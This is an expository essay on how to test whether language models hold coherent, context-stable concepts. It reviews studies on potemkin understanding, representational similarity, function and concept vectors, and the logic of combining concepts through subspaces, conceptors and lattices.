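Mancoridis and colleagues define potemkin understanding using a "keystone", a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation of the concept is correct on every question in the keystone but wrong somewhere else. In the main test, the keystone was a request to define the concept.

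To measure whether models agreed with themselves, the researchers had each one write an example or a non-example of a concept and then asked it, in a separate query, whether the text was an example. This table gives the plain error rates. (The paper doubles the rates for the two yes-or-no tasks, so that guessing scores 1.)

| Model | Wrong classification | Failed to write an example | Failed to edit one | Disagreed with its own text |
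|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| All models in each test | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

A model can agree with itself and still be wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at writing examples but often rejected its own, while DeepSeek-R1 almost never disagreed with itself and still failed 39% of the time. Suppose a model is asked for 100 birds and names 97 birds and 3 bats. It later rejects 2 of the birds and 1 of the bats, but accepts the other 2 bats. Its validity is 0.97, and it disagrees with itself in 3 cases out of 100, but only one of these involves a bat. The tester therefore needs to know the right answers as well as the model's examples and its later judgments of them.

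A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. It also complains that the study has no human baseline, that doubling the rates makes them look worse, and that the material on psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. (The post goes too far the other way by also halving the rates for writing and editing, which the paper had not doubled.)

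The lack of a human baseline is the most serious of these problems. The writing task was also harder than giving an example. A model might have to illustrate two psychological biases while avoiding a third, or write about friendship in dialogue using the word "gravity". Some failures may therefore have had little to do with the concept. However, Mancoridis and colleagues also tried stricter keystones, which required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and found that these predicted later success only slightly better.

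The newest models in the study, from early 2025, reason at length before they answer. Two of them, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, disagreed with their own examples in 2% of cases or fewer, so this kind of incoherence already looked fixable. They did much worse in another test, in which models wrote questions, answered them (sometimes wrongly on purpose), and then graded the answers. With the doubling undone, o3-mini's grades were wrong 33% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 25%, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. The post describes this result as puzzling. One possible explanation is that writing a subtly wrong answer on purpose and then catching it takes skills that have little to do with having the concept.

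For PREDATOR, some disagreement is reasonable because some cases, such as the robin, are borderline. Testing the same people in two sessions, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did, would provide the missing human baseline for how much disagreement to expect.

### Sampling inside latent space

All these tests treat the model as a whole, so it can pass by reciting a list. A tester can make this harder by asking for birds that meet unusual conditions, such as being heavier than a cat and nesting underground, since few lists in the training text are organised that way. But a good answer doesn't show which internal representation produced it. To test a particular representation, the tester can insert points drawn from it into the network, as in MAxBench.

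People can also steer a generator through its latent space. Harrison and colleagues had participants do this with sliders for StyleGAN, an image generator. In *VoiceMe* (2022), participants adjusted a speech generator along one principal component at a time until the voice suited a face. These samples reveal the participants' concepts, not the generator's, because the participants decide what counts as a good match.

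The main danger of sampling in latent space is drawing points that have no meaning in the network. In the toy layer, the point (2.25, 3.95, −0.8) lies on the line through the robin and the penguin, on the robin's side and ten times as far from the line's centre as the robin is. The probe scores it at 5.3, against 1.7 for the robin, which would make it the best example of a bird. But no sentence gives an activation anywhere near it, and the network would probably turn it into nonsense. An algorithm that searches for high probe scores will move towards such points. A Markov chain that sampled in proportion to the exponential of the score would never converge, because the score rises without limit. It needs a distribution that falls off away from real activations, such as a Gaussian (or a suitable energy function, which is low where the concept applies).

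When sampled points are close to real activations, later layers can fill in details that the points don't specify. If a point only nudges the text towards animals, later layers may still choose "robin", and the tester will wrongly credit the point with specifying a bird. Inserting random vectors of the same size, or points from a representation of MAMMAL, would show how many birds the network names anyway. The examples may also be repetitive, since a hundred different points may all decode to "robin".

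A shape that only reproduces the birds used to build it is the equivalent of a memorised list. To rule this out, the tester can fit the shape without any sentences about owls and then check whether samples from it ever produce an owl. If they do, and do so more often than the random vectors, that is good evidence that the shape represents more than the birds used to build it.

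## Testing whether a concept stays the same when the context changes

A bird in a zoo and a bird on a dinner plate are both birds, but the one on the plate is probably a chicken and won't fly. A network that represented "bird" identically in both contexts would miss this difference. If its representation of BIRD changes because a question is multiple-choice, on the other hand, the change has nothing to do with birds. A tester who applies the invariance criterion to BIRD might sort the changes of context as follows:

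| What changes | Example | What should stay the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question format | open question → multiple choice | everything about birds | how to give the answer |
| Language | "bird" → "oiseau" | everything about birds | which word to produce |
| Wording | "bird" → "feathered animal that lays eggs" | which animals count | emphasis |
| Situation | zoo → dinner plate | being a bird | likely species, whether it is alive |
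| Sense | "garden bird" → "early bird" | nothing | everything |

Even the row for language needs care, because a word and its usual translation can differ in meaning. Spanish uses "ave" for birds in general and "pájaro" mostly for small ones, so it is correct for a network to represent "pájaro" slightly differently from "bird".

### Comparing similarities

The tester next writes prompts that differ only in the feature being tested. To test question format, for example, half the prompts could be open questions about birds and half could be multiple-choice. The two halves should mention different species, because otherwise a match between them might come from the word "robin" rather than from BIRD. The tester also needs both kinds of prompts for other concepts, such as FISH, for comparison.

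The tester then records an activation for each prompt at the same position, usually the last token, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. Raw cosines can mislead because activations tend to share a large component. Suppose the average activation over many words is (10, 0), and two words have activations (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, but it becomes −1 once the average is subtracted. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average over its whole vocabulary for this reason.

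Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, summarises all these comparisons in one number. It can be applied to whole activations or to smaller parts of the network, such as attention heads. A layer's attention mechanism consists of several dozen of these heads, and each one carries some information from earlier tokens to the current one. Here are invented cosines for one head and four prompts:

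| | Bird, open | Bird, choice | Fish, open | Fish, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, open | 1 | | | |
| Bird, choice | 0.80 | 1 | | |
| Fish, open | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1 | |
| Fish, choice | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1 |

The two pairs that share a concept have an average cosine of 0.78, and the four that don't average 0.28. For RSA, the tester makes a second matrix, with 1 for each pair that shares a concept and 0 for every other pair. The score is the rank correlation between the two matrices, leaving out the diagonal. The cosines 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.80 have ranks 1 to 6. In the second matrix, the four zeros share rank 2.5 and the two ones share rank 5.5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.83.

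Suppose another head gives 0.90 and 0.85 to the pairs that share a format, 0.10 and 0.05 to the pairs that share a concept, and almost 0 to the rest. Its RSA score for concept is exactly 0. If the tester makes a matrix for format instead, this head scores 0.83 and the earlier one scores 0.

The earlier head ranks both same-concept pairs above all the others but scores 0.83 rather than 1, because the second matrix has many ties. The highest possible score falls as the number of concepts grows. With seven concepts and 150 prompts for each, only 14% of pairs share a concept, and no head can score above about 0.60. RSA also uses only the order of the similarities, so it can't distinguish a small gap between concepts from a large one. Testers should therefore also report the average similarities and compare the score with scores for shuffled labels.

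### Function vectors and concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson used RSA to examine seven relations between words: opposite, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Category is the closest to BIRD, since it links "robin" to "bird". Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation and left the last one unfinished, as in "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". The prompts came in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in total. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

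Earlier work had found that a few attention heads carry much of the information about which relation to apply. To find these heads, researchers spoil the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent relation. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measure how much the right answer gains:

effect = P("dirty" | spoiled prompt, head replaced) − P("dirty" | spoiled prompt)

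A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads with the largest effects. Adding the function vector for opposites to a network's activation can make the network answer "slow" when given "fast", without any examples. Because function vectors work across a range of prompts, researchers had often treated them as representations of the concept itself.

Opiełka and his co-authors found that function vectors depend heavily on prompt format. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular, while vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the larger Llama model.

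The researchers then ranked all the heads by their RSA score for concept and added up the outputs of the top few to get what they call a concept vector. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though format still had some effect, with an average cosine of 0.55 within a question type. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because the researchers had selected heads that grouped prompts by concept.

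Adding the vectors to activations on new prompts gives better evidence. These prompts mixed examples of opposites with examples of English-to-French translation, so either relation could apply to the last word. When the last word was "salty", the larger Llama model gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The researchers then added vectors for the relation "opposite", taken from each of the three formats.

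| Format the vector came from | Largest gains with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", 31 and 27 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple-choice, English | an opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The function vector from French prompts produced French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that begins an answer such as "(a)". The concept vectors produced "sweet" every time. When the test used Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English made the model more likely to give the Spanish opposite, so they seem to represent the relation without the language. However, concept vectors usually had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched. They also did almost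 nothing unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation.

The heads behind the two kinds of vector were mostly different, but not completely unrelated. In all four models, none of the top five heads for function vectors was among the top five for concept vectors. That would be expected by chance, since even the smallest model has hundreds of heads. But in the smaller Llama model, the top 100 heads for each kind had 28 in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

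The network may have a common representation of the relation even though the function vectors for the two formats are nearly perpendicular. Suppose the first number in a vector represents "opposite", the second an open-ended format and the third a multiple-choice format. The vectors for the two formats might then be (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5). Their cosine is only 0.04, but a probe could easily read the first number, which is the same in both. *Causality ≠ Invariance* argues that perpendicular vectors rule out a common component that a linear method could find, but this example shows that they don't. One of the paper's experiments also suggests that some useful information carries over between formats. When the researchers took a head's output from multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into spoiled open-ended English prompts, the right answer's probability rose by as much as 0.23. The reverse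 raised it by at most 0.02. A more direct test would train a probe on activations from one format and try it on the other.

An earlier study of concept vectors, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found no stable representation of PREVIOUS and NEXT in Llama 3.1. Prompts about familiar lists, such as the days of the week, formed one group, while prompts about the position of a letter or word in an arbitrary string formed others. The models also had trouble generalising these two concepts to letter-string puzzles. But the concept vector was often right when the model's answer was wrong. If a model completes "robin → ?" with "red", it may still have represented the relation correctly and failed at a later step.

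### The same concept in several languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether language and concept can vary independently inside a network. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate the German word for BOOK into Italian and the other to translate the French word for LEMON into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt to the last token of the second, one layer at a time, and recorded the model's answer.

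| Layer of the copied activation | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | LEMON in Chinese |
| 12–16 | LEMON in Italian |
| 17–31 | BOOK in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied activation changed the language but not the concept. This suggests that the network determines the output language before the concept. But the result doesn't show whether the network has one representation of BOOK for all languages, or has separate German and French ones and translates between particular pairs of languages.

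To choose between these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for BOOK over prompts in several languages and inserted the average where the network was processing the French word for "lemon". The network then translated BOOK into Chinese, and did so better than when the inserted activation came from a single language. If each language had its own representation, the average should have been a mixture that the network couldn't use. The result held in seven models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. A model could also define the concept from the averaged activation.

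Averaging over languages may help because it removes the quirks of each one. The English word "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but the German "Fledermaus" means only the animal, so the average should be closer to the animal meaning.

A representation shared across languages may still favor one of them. Earlier work that Dumas and colleagues cite found that decoding the middle layers of such models directly into words yields English words before words in the target language. A model trained mostly on English might therefore represent both "ave" and "pájaro" as something close to the English "bird". It would then pass a test of invariance across languages because it had lost a distinction that Spanish speakers make. The tester can check for this by asking the model which of the two words fits a sparrow and which fits an ostrich.

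### The same concept in different tasks

People use the same concept for many purposes, such as listing the features of a crocodile, saying whether it is more like a lizard or a hammer, or rating how similar it is to a snake. If the same concept underlies all three answers, they should imply roughly the same similarities between crocodiles and other things.

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The human data came from three tasks:

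- Belgian students listed features in Dutch, and four raters checked which features applied to which items.
- Eighteen Americans made 3,600 choices about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- Ten people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

GPT-3 did the same tasks. The researchers used each task's data to produce a map of the 30 items. They rotated and rescaled one map to fit another as closely as possible, and calculated how much of the variation in distances the two maps shared.

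| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Choices and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

Suresh and colleagues suggest that human behaviour in different tasks depends on a shared conceptual "core", and that language models may lack one because they compute each word's representation from the surrounding text.

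The table gives only limited support for this conclusion. The agreement between GPT-3's features and its choices was 0.72, equal to the lowest human figure. Most of GPT-3's incoherence comes from the ratings, and it may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. For the human figures, different people did each task and the researchers combined their answers, which removes much of the noise. These figures therefore don't show how coherent any one person's concepts are. Because tools and reptiles are so different, any two maps that put them far apart will agree fairly well, even if they arrange the reptiles quite differently. A test with thirty kinds of bird would be much harder for both people and models.

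GPT-3 is also several generations old, and later studies cover parts of the question. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), twenty people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. The larger models agreed more closely with people, although size explained only 16% of the variation. This measures agreement on a single task, and a model could do well on it while contradicting itself on another.

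Schiekiera and colleagues gave eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters two tasks involving 5,000 nouns. In one, a model saw a noun and 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In the other, it gave five free associations to a noun. The researchers calculated how similar the nouns were according to each task and correlated the results with similarities between the models' activations. The average correlation was 0.43 for the choices and 0.18 for the associations.

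Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the kind of data each task gives, so it may not be further evidence that a model's concepts depend on the task. Each noun had roughly 600 answers in each task. In the choice task, the answers all came from the same list, and every noun appeared with every other noun once. Free associations can be any word, so two similar nouns may share few answers. A model might associate "robin" with "red", "worm" and "spring", and "wren" with "tiny", "brown" and "hedge". By this measure the two birds would have nothing in common, even if their activations were very close. A low match between two tasks can therefore come from sparse data rather than from an unstable concept. To settle whether a model's concepts depend on the task, someone would need to give all three of Suresh's tasks to a current model and to a single group of people.

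### Concepts from descriptions

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much more stability inside models than Suresh and colleagues found in behaviour. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to name the thing described. The prompt begins with a few example descriptions paired with the right words. These examples are the context, and the researchers varied their number and content.

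Llama 3 70B named the right object 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. The researchers also measured how similar the model's internal representations of different objects were to each other, and compared these similarities with the ones they found after 120 examples. The correlation rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24, so once the model has a couple of dozen examples, it hardly matters which ones they are. Across 67 models, those whose similarities were closest to Llama 3 70B's also tended to do best on other tests of language and reasoning.

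In a variation of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the model a misleading example that paired the description it would later have to name with a random letter or word. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong answer. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word. For BIRD, this would mean that correct examples for FISH and HAMMER help the model ignore a false label on the description of a bird, which a table that matched descriptions with words could not do.

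The similarities inside the model also matched human judgements fairly well. Using them to sort objects into categories such as animals and food gave the right category 91% of the time. They were less good at predicting which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out, getting 52% right. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 68%. The model did worst when people relied on colour or texture.

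These results don't contradict those from Suresh's study, because the contexts in the reverse dictionary task are much more alike. Every prompt has the form "description ⇒ word", and only the examples change. Part of the stability also has a simpler explanation. The researchers read the activation immediately before the model names the object, when much of it is information about the next word. If the model is about to write "moon" in two contexts, the activations will be similar for that reason alone. A tester could check this by asking for the answer in another language, or by asking a yes-or-no question about the described object, so that the next word is no longer its English name. Xu and colleagues caution that models may not use these representations when they write ordinary text.

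### Context as a shift

In the reverse dictionary task, the similarities between concepts stayed stable, but their positions did not. Every position can change while all the similarities stay the same. Suppose BIRD is at (2, 1) and FISH is at (1, 2), and a new context rotates the whole latent space by 90 degrees, moving them to (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). The cosine between BIRD's old and new positions is 0, so BIRD fails the invariance criterion completely, but the cosine between BIRD and FISH is 0.8 in both contexts.

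Hu and colleagues studied such movements in 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In their framework, a concept is a cloud of points, one for each context, and a context moves each concept by

shift(c, k) = r(c, k) − r(c, neutral)

The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Five other prompts directed attention to the concept's category, its look and feel, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The researchers computed the shifts for about 1,000 words.

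No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation among the shifts, and Hu and colleagues conclude that context can't be reduced to one shared shift. But this percentage describes how the shifts vary around their average, so it doesn't measure how large the average is. They also found that a typical shift was 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. So each context did have a substantial common effect, as well as a large individual effect. A tester can reasonably subtract the average shift first, though this won't remove all the influence of the context.

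The individual effects were partly predictable. Words for concrete things stayed closer to the common direction than abstract words (correlations between −0.21 and −0.41), and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations between −0.22 and −0.32). BIRD is concrete, so its shifts should be closer to the average than those of a concept such as JUSTICE.

To predict how a context moves BIRD in one model, Hu and colleagues looked up which words move most like BIRD in another model, and averaged those words' shifts in the first. If FISH has a weight of 0.8 and HAMMER 0.2, the prediction is

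0.8 × shift(FISH) + 0.2 × shift(HAMMER)

These predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights, which were close to useless. The shifts were also more similar across models that scored well on a broad knowledge test, and the score mattered more than model size.

### Can lawful change replace invariance?

If context moves concepts according to a rule, a tester might accept that rule in place of strict sameness. *Causality ≠ Invariance* draws a related distinction between invariance, where the representation doesn't change, and equivariance, where it changes in step with the input. The paper describes concept vectors as closer to invariance and function vectors as closer to equivariance. In symbols, the weaker requirement would be

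r(c, k′) = Mₖₖ′ r(c, k)

where Mₖₖ′ is a transformation that depends on the two contexts but is the same for every concept. In the example of the rotated space, it is a turn of 90 degrees.

The rule has to predict the new positions of concepts that weren't used to find it. With 1,000 concepts and several thousand dimensions, you can nearly always find a matrix that maps every old position exactly to its new one, even if the new positions are random. Hu and colleagues' predictions don't fully meet this condition. They used BIRD's shift in one model to predict its shift in another, which shows that models share a pattern but doesn't give a rule for getting from BIRD's old position to its new one.

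Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, come closer. They again used the reverse dictionary task, with a different set of examples for each of two contexts. For each context, they found the subspace that held the concepts in the middle and late layers of Llama 3.1 70B. They used some of the concepts to work out a rotation (possibly with a reflection) from one subspace to the other. They then took two left-out concepts, say OWL and MOON, rotated the difference from MOON to OWL in one context, and added it to the activation for MOON in the other. This moved the model's answer from "moon" towards "owl", with nearly as much effect as a difference taken from the second context itself. A difference that went through a random subspace had much less effect.

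This is good evidence of lawful change, but only over a narrow range of contexts, since the two sets of examples had the same format and purpose. Nobody has shown in this way that a single rotation maps all concepts from a zoo context to a dinner context. It would be surprising if one did, because BIRD and COW become food at dinner while SPOON remains a spoon.

For positions in latent space, it is reasonable to require lawful change instead of invariance. The network's later layers can undo a rotation, so a concept that moves by a known rule can still play the same role in both contexts. This would also satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about turtles, rabbits and Ferraris, provided the network treats the two forms of "rabbits" as the same concept. But a network that swapped BIRD and FISH in every French sentence would also change lawfully, and it would be wrong about birds in French.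 The tester therefore still has to check that the model draws the same correct conclusions in every context that preserves the meaning, such as that a bird is an animal and that a bat isn't a bird.

### Abstract rules in pictures

All the concepts so far had words that could link their different contexts. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used puzzles with coloured grids instead. Each puzzle shows three grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to new grids. In one puzzle, for example, the rule is to turn every object inside a rectangle green. The researchers generated 100 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, including INSIDE AND OUTSIDE, COUNT and SAME AND DIFFERENT, and gave each puzzle ten test grids.

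Of the eight openly available reasoning models that Mondorf and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. The researchers take this as a failure to apply rules consistently. But solving all ten is hard, because even a solver with a 90% chance of getting each grid right would do it in only 35% of puzzles. If Qwen's errors had been spread at random over all the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles, so it evidently had a firm grasp of some rules and only a partial grasp of others.

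Some of the inconsistency may come from the small number of examples. The researchers also trained a much smaller network on the puzzles from scratch. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of cases with three examples per puzzle, and in 58% with 24 examples.

The researchers then looked at how Qwen3.5-27B represented the puzzles after reading the three examples. For each puzzle, they measured how often another puzzle with the same label was closer in latent space than one with a different label. Chance is 50%. In the early layers, puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. By layer 39, puzzles were grouped most strongly by the action required, such as recolouring, moving or removing objects (73%), and less strongly by the intended concept (65%). Visual resemblance explained little of the grouping by action, which was still 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

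The network's representation of INSIDE AND OUTSIDE changed considerably with what the solver had to do to the objects inside. A person who sorted the same puzzles into the 16 concepts agreed with the intended label 97% of the time, so the concepts were easy to recognise. But the network did group the puzzles by action, and this grouping held across different concepts and layouts. A tester who looks only for the expected concept would record a weak result and miss this. If BIRD turned out to be unstable across contexts, it would be worth checking whether the network has a stable category close to it, such as flying animals or poultry.

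## The mathematics of combining concepts by and, or and not

The combination criterion treats "and", "or" and "not" as intersection, union and complement. These operations obey several laws, and five of them matter here:

- **Distribution:** a predator that is a bird or a fish is either a predatory bird or a predatory fish.
- **Excluded middle:** everything is either a bird or not a bird.
- **Double negation:** whatever isn't a non-bird is a bird.
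- **De Morgan's law:** whatever isn't "a bird or a predator" is neither a bird nor a predator.
- **Repetition:** "a bird and a bird" means the same as "a bird".

All sets of points obey these laws, whatever their shape. But testers usually fit a particular kind of shape to a concept, and true intersections, unions and complements may produce a different kind. For example, the intersection of two discs can be a lens. Testers can instead use operations that always produce the same kind of shape, but they may then lose some of the laws.

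### Why curved surfaces miss each other

A point on a j-dimensional surface in n-dimensional space has to satisfy n − j independent conditions. For example, a sheet of paper in a room has two dimensions and imposes one condition, because a point's position along and across the sheet fixes its height. A point on two surfaces, of dimensions j and k, has to satisfy both sets of conditions. The dimension of the overlap is therefore

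n − (n − j) − (n − k) = j + k − n

In a room, two sheets that cross share a line (2 + 2 − 3 = 1), and a sheet and a wire meet at a point (2 + 1 − 3 = 0). For two wires the rule gives −1, so they generically don't meet, meaning that if they happen to touch, almost any tiny shift of one wire separates them.

Suppose BIRD and PREDATOR are both ten-dimensional surfaces in a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers. The expected dimension of their intersection is 10 + 10 − 4,096 = −4,076, so they generically have no point in common. If "and" meant intersection, "bird and predator" would then pick out nothing, even though owls are both. Two surfaces of equal dimension would generically each need 2,048 dimensions to meet even at isolated points.

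A trained network need not arrange its surfaces generically. If both surfaces lie in the same flat 15-dimensional slice of latent space, we can treat n as 15, and where they cross they share a five-dimensional surface. If one surface contains the activation of every bird and the other that of every predator, they must meet at the activations of owls. But a tester can only estimate the two surfaces, each from a limited sample of sentences, and even small errors can separate the estimates where the true surfaces meet. The fitted surfaces will therefore almost certainly miss each other, though the owl activations will lie close to both.

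The usual remedy is to thicken each surface into a region by including every point within some distance r of it. The regions have all 4,096 dimensions, so their overlap can too. If activations typically differ from a ten-dimensional surface by s in each of the other 4,086 directions, their total distance from it is about √4,086 × s, or 64 times s. An r many times larger than s can therefore still exclude nearly every bird. But if r is at least half the gap between the surfaces, the regions overlap midway between them, whether or not any real activation lies there. A tester can set r so that the region for BIRD includes, for example, 95% of the birds left out of the fit, do the same for PREDATOR, and then check whether new owls fall in the overlap.

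Combining concepts with "or" can produce a shape that isn't a manifold. Two crossing lines form an X, which has four arms near the crossing point and so doesn't look like a piece of a line there. The same happens where the surfaces for BIRD and PREDATOR cross at the owls, so a tester who samples by moving along a surface's coordinates has no single set of coordinates there. "Not" causes a different problem, because the complement of a ten-dimensional surface is almost the whole space. It contains a random point with probability 1, and it also contains a robin whose activation is slightly off the fitted surface. NOT BIRD and NOT PREDATOR would then differ only on a set with zero volume.

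### Subspaces and quantum logic

Subspaces are flat and pass through the origin. One can define "and", "or" and "not" so that applying them to subspaces always gives another subspace. For "and", one takes the points that the two subspaces share. For "or", one takes their sum, which contains every point made by adding a point of the first to a point of the second. For "not", one takes the orthogonal complement, which contains every vector perpendicular to the whole subspace. Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, point out that for boxes, cones and several other popular shapes, at least one of the three operations can produce a different kind of shape.

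Projection, which moves each point to the nearest point of a subspace, also describes these operations. If P is the projection for BIRD, the projection for NOT BIRD takes each point v to v − Pv. For "and", one projects alternately onto BIRD and PREDATOR until the point converges. If the two subspaces are lines at an angle of 60 degrees, each projection after the first halves the point's distance from the origin, so the point converges to the origin, the only point the lines share. By the dimension rule, two generic ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space also share only the origin, so "and" gives something useful only if training has made them share directions.

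Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann described this logic in 1936 for the states of physical systems, which is why people call it quantum logic. Widdows, Kitto and Cohen (2021), in *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with ordinary Boolean logic, which works with subsets. The distributive law is the main casualty. In a plane, let BIRD be the horizontal axis, FISH the vertical axis and PREDATOR the diagonal between them. The sum of BIRD and FISH is the whole plane, so

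PREDATOR and (BIRD or FISH) = PREDATOR

But the diagonal meets each axis only at the origin, so

(PREDATOR and BIRD) or (PREDATOR and FISH) = the origin alone

By this logic every predator is a bird or a fish, yet no predator is a bird and none is a fish.

The sum causes the trouble because it contains many points that are in neither subspace. Sometimes people do use "or" to include values in between. Widdows and colleagues give the example of someone who says that Oxford is 70 or 80 miles from Birmingham and that buses leave at 9 or 11. A listener will accept a distance of 74 miles but won't expect a bus at 10. The "or" in "a bird or a fish" is like the one in the bus times. A sum of subspaces may therefore suit an attribute that varies continuously, such as body size, but it doesn't suit kinds of animal.

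Negation leaves a similar gap. The sum of BIRD and NOT BIRD is the whole space, so the law of excluded middle formally holds, but most points are in neither. In the toy layer described earlier, the robin (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and the penguin (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) define BIRD as a plane through the origin. The bat, at (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), is neither in this plane nor perpendicular to it. About 72% of its squared length lies in the plane and 28% outside, so one could call it 72% bird. Real models usually have the opposite problem, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average only 0.24% of its squared length in a ten-dimensional subspace and so counts as almost entirely NOT BIRD. Maudlin (2018) explains in *The Labyrinth of Quantum Theory* that physicists face the same gap when they read subspaces as statements. If the system's state is neither in the subspace nor perpendicular to it, the statement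 is neither true nor false.

Every predator that is a bird or a fish is in fact one or the other, so a representation that implies otherwise is wrong about predators, even if networks follow a different logic from ours. Hilary Putnam once argued that physics should replace classical logic with quantum logic, a view he later abandoned. Whatever the merits of that proposal in physics, it wouldn't make the representation correct about animals.

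### Soft subspaces

A conceptor, which Herbert Jaeger invented to control another kind of neural network, is a softer version of a subspace. It keeps a share of each direction, between 0 and 1, that is larger where the concept's activations are larger. "Not" replaces a share a with 1 − a. If two conceptors keep shares a and b of the same direction, "and" gives

ab / (a + b − ab)

and De Morgan's law then fixes the formula for "or". *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) proves that these operations obey De Morgan's laws and double negation, and that the order and grouping of concepts make no difference.

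But BIRD AND BIRD doesn't always equal BIRD. If BIRD keeps half of some direction, BIRD AND BIRD keeps 0.25/0.75, or a third, of it. The law of excluded middle fails too, since BIRD OR NOT BIRD keeps only two thirds of that direction rather than all of it.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues used conceptors to change what language models write (*Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, 2026). They conclude that "and" is meaningful only when two concepts share many directions, while "not" works well when they share few. The geometry predicts this, because if BIRD and PREDATOR barely overlap, "and" keeps little, and removing BIRD does little damage to PREDATOR. A tester should therefore measure the overlap before deciding that a model has failed to combine two concepts.

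### Half-spaces and lattices

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, notes that a raw direction cannot express the absence of a concept. Reversing the BIRD direction picks out whatever scores lowest on it, which might be furniture or nonsense. Adding a threshold solves this by creating a dividing plane, so that everything on the far side is NOT BIRD.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds concepts from such half-spaces. Each attribute m has a direction dₘ and a threshold τₘ, and a concept with a set Y of attributes is the region

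R(Y) = all points v with v · dₘ ≥ τₘ for every m in Y

Adding an attribute adds a condition, so it can remove points from the region but never add any. Suppose the only attributes are feathers and hunting. Pigeons, robins and owls have feathers, and owls and sharks hunt. "Feathers" picks out three animals, while "feathers and hunting" picks out only the owl. Pooling the attributes of BIRD (feathers) and PREDATOR (hunting) therefore gives exactly the intersection of their extensions.

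Xiong combines this geometry with formal concept analysis, which pairs objects with attributes as in the lattice of definitions described earlier. We find a concept by starting with some animals, listing the attributes they all share, and collecting every animal that has those attributes. Pigeons and robins share feathers, but owls have feathers too, so the concept in this example is {pigeon, robin, owl} rather than {pigeon, robin}. The concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a largest concept below both and a smallest concept above both.

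The lattice treats "or" as generalisation rather than union. It uses the smallest concept that covers both concepts, found by keeping only the attributes they share. BIRD and PREDATOR share none in this example, so BIRD OR PREDATOR covers all the animals under consideration. If a cow is among them, it counts as "a bird or a predator".

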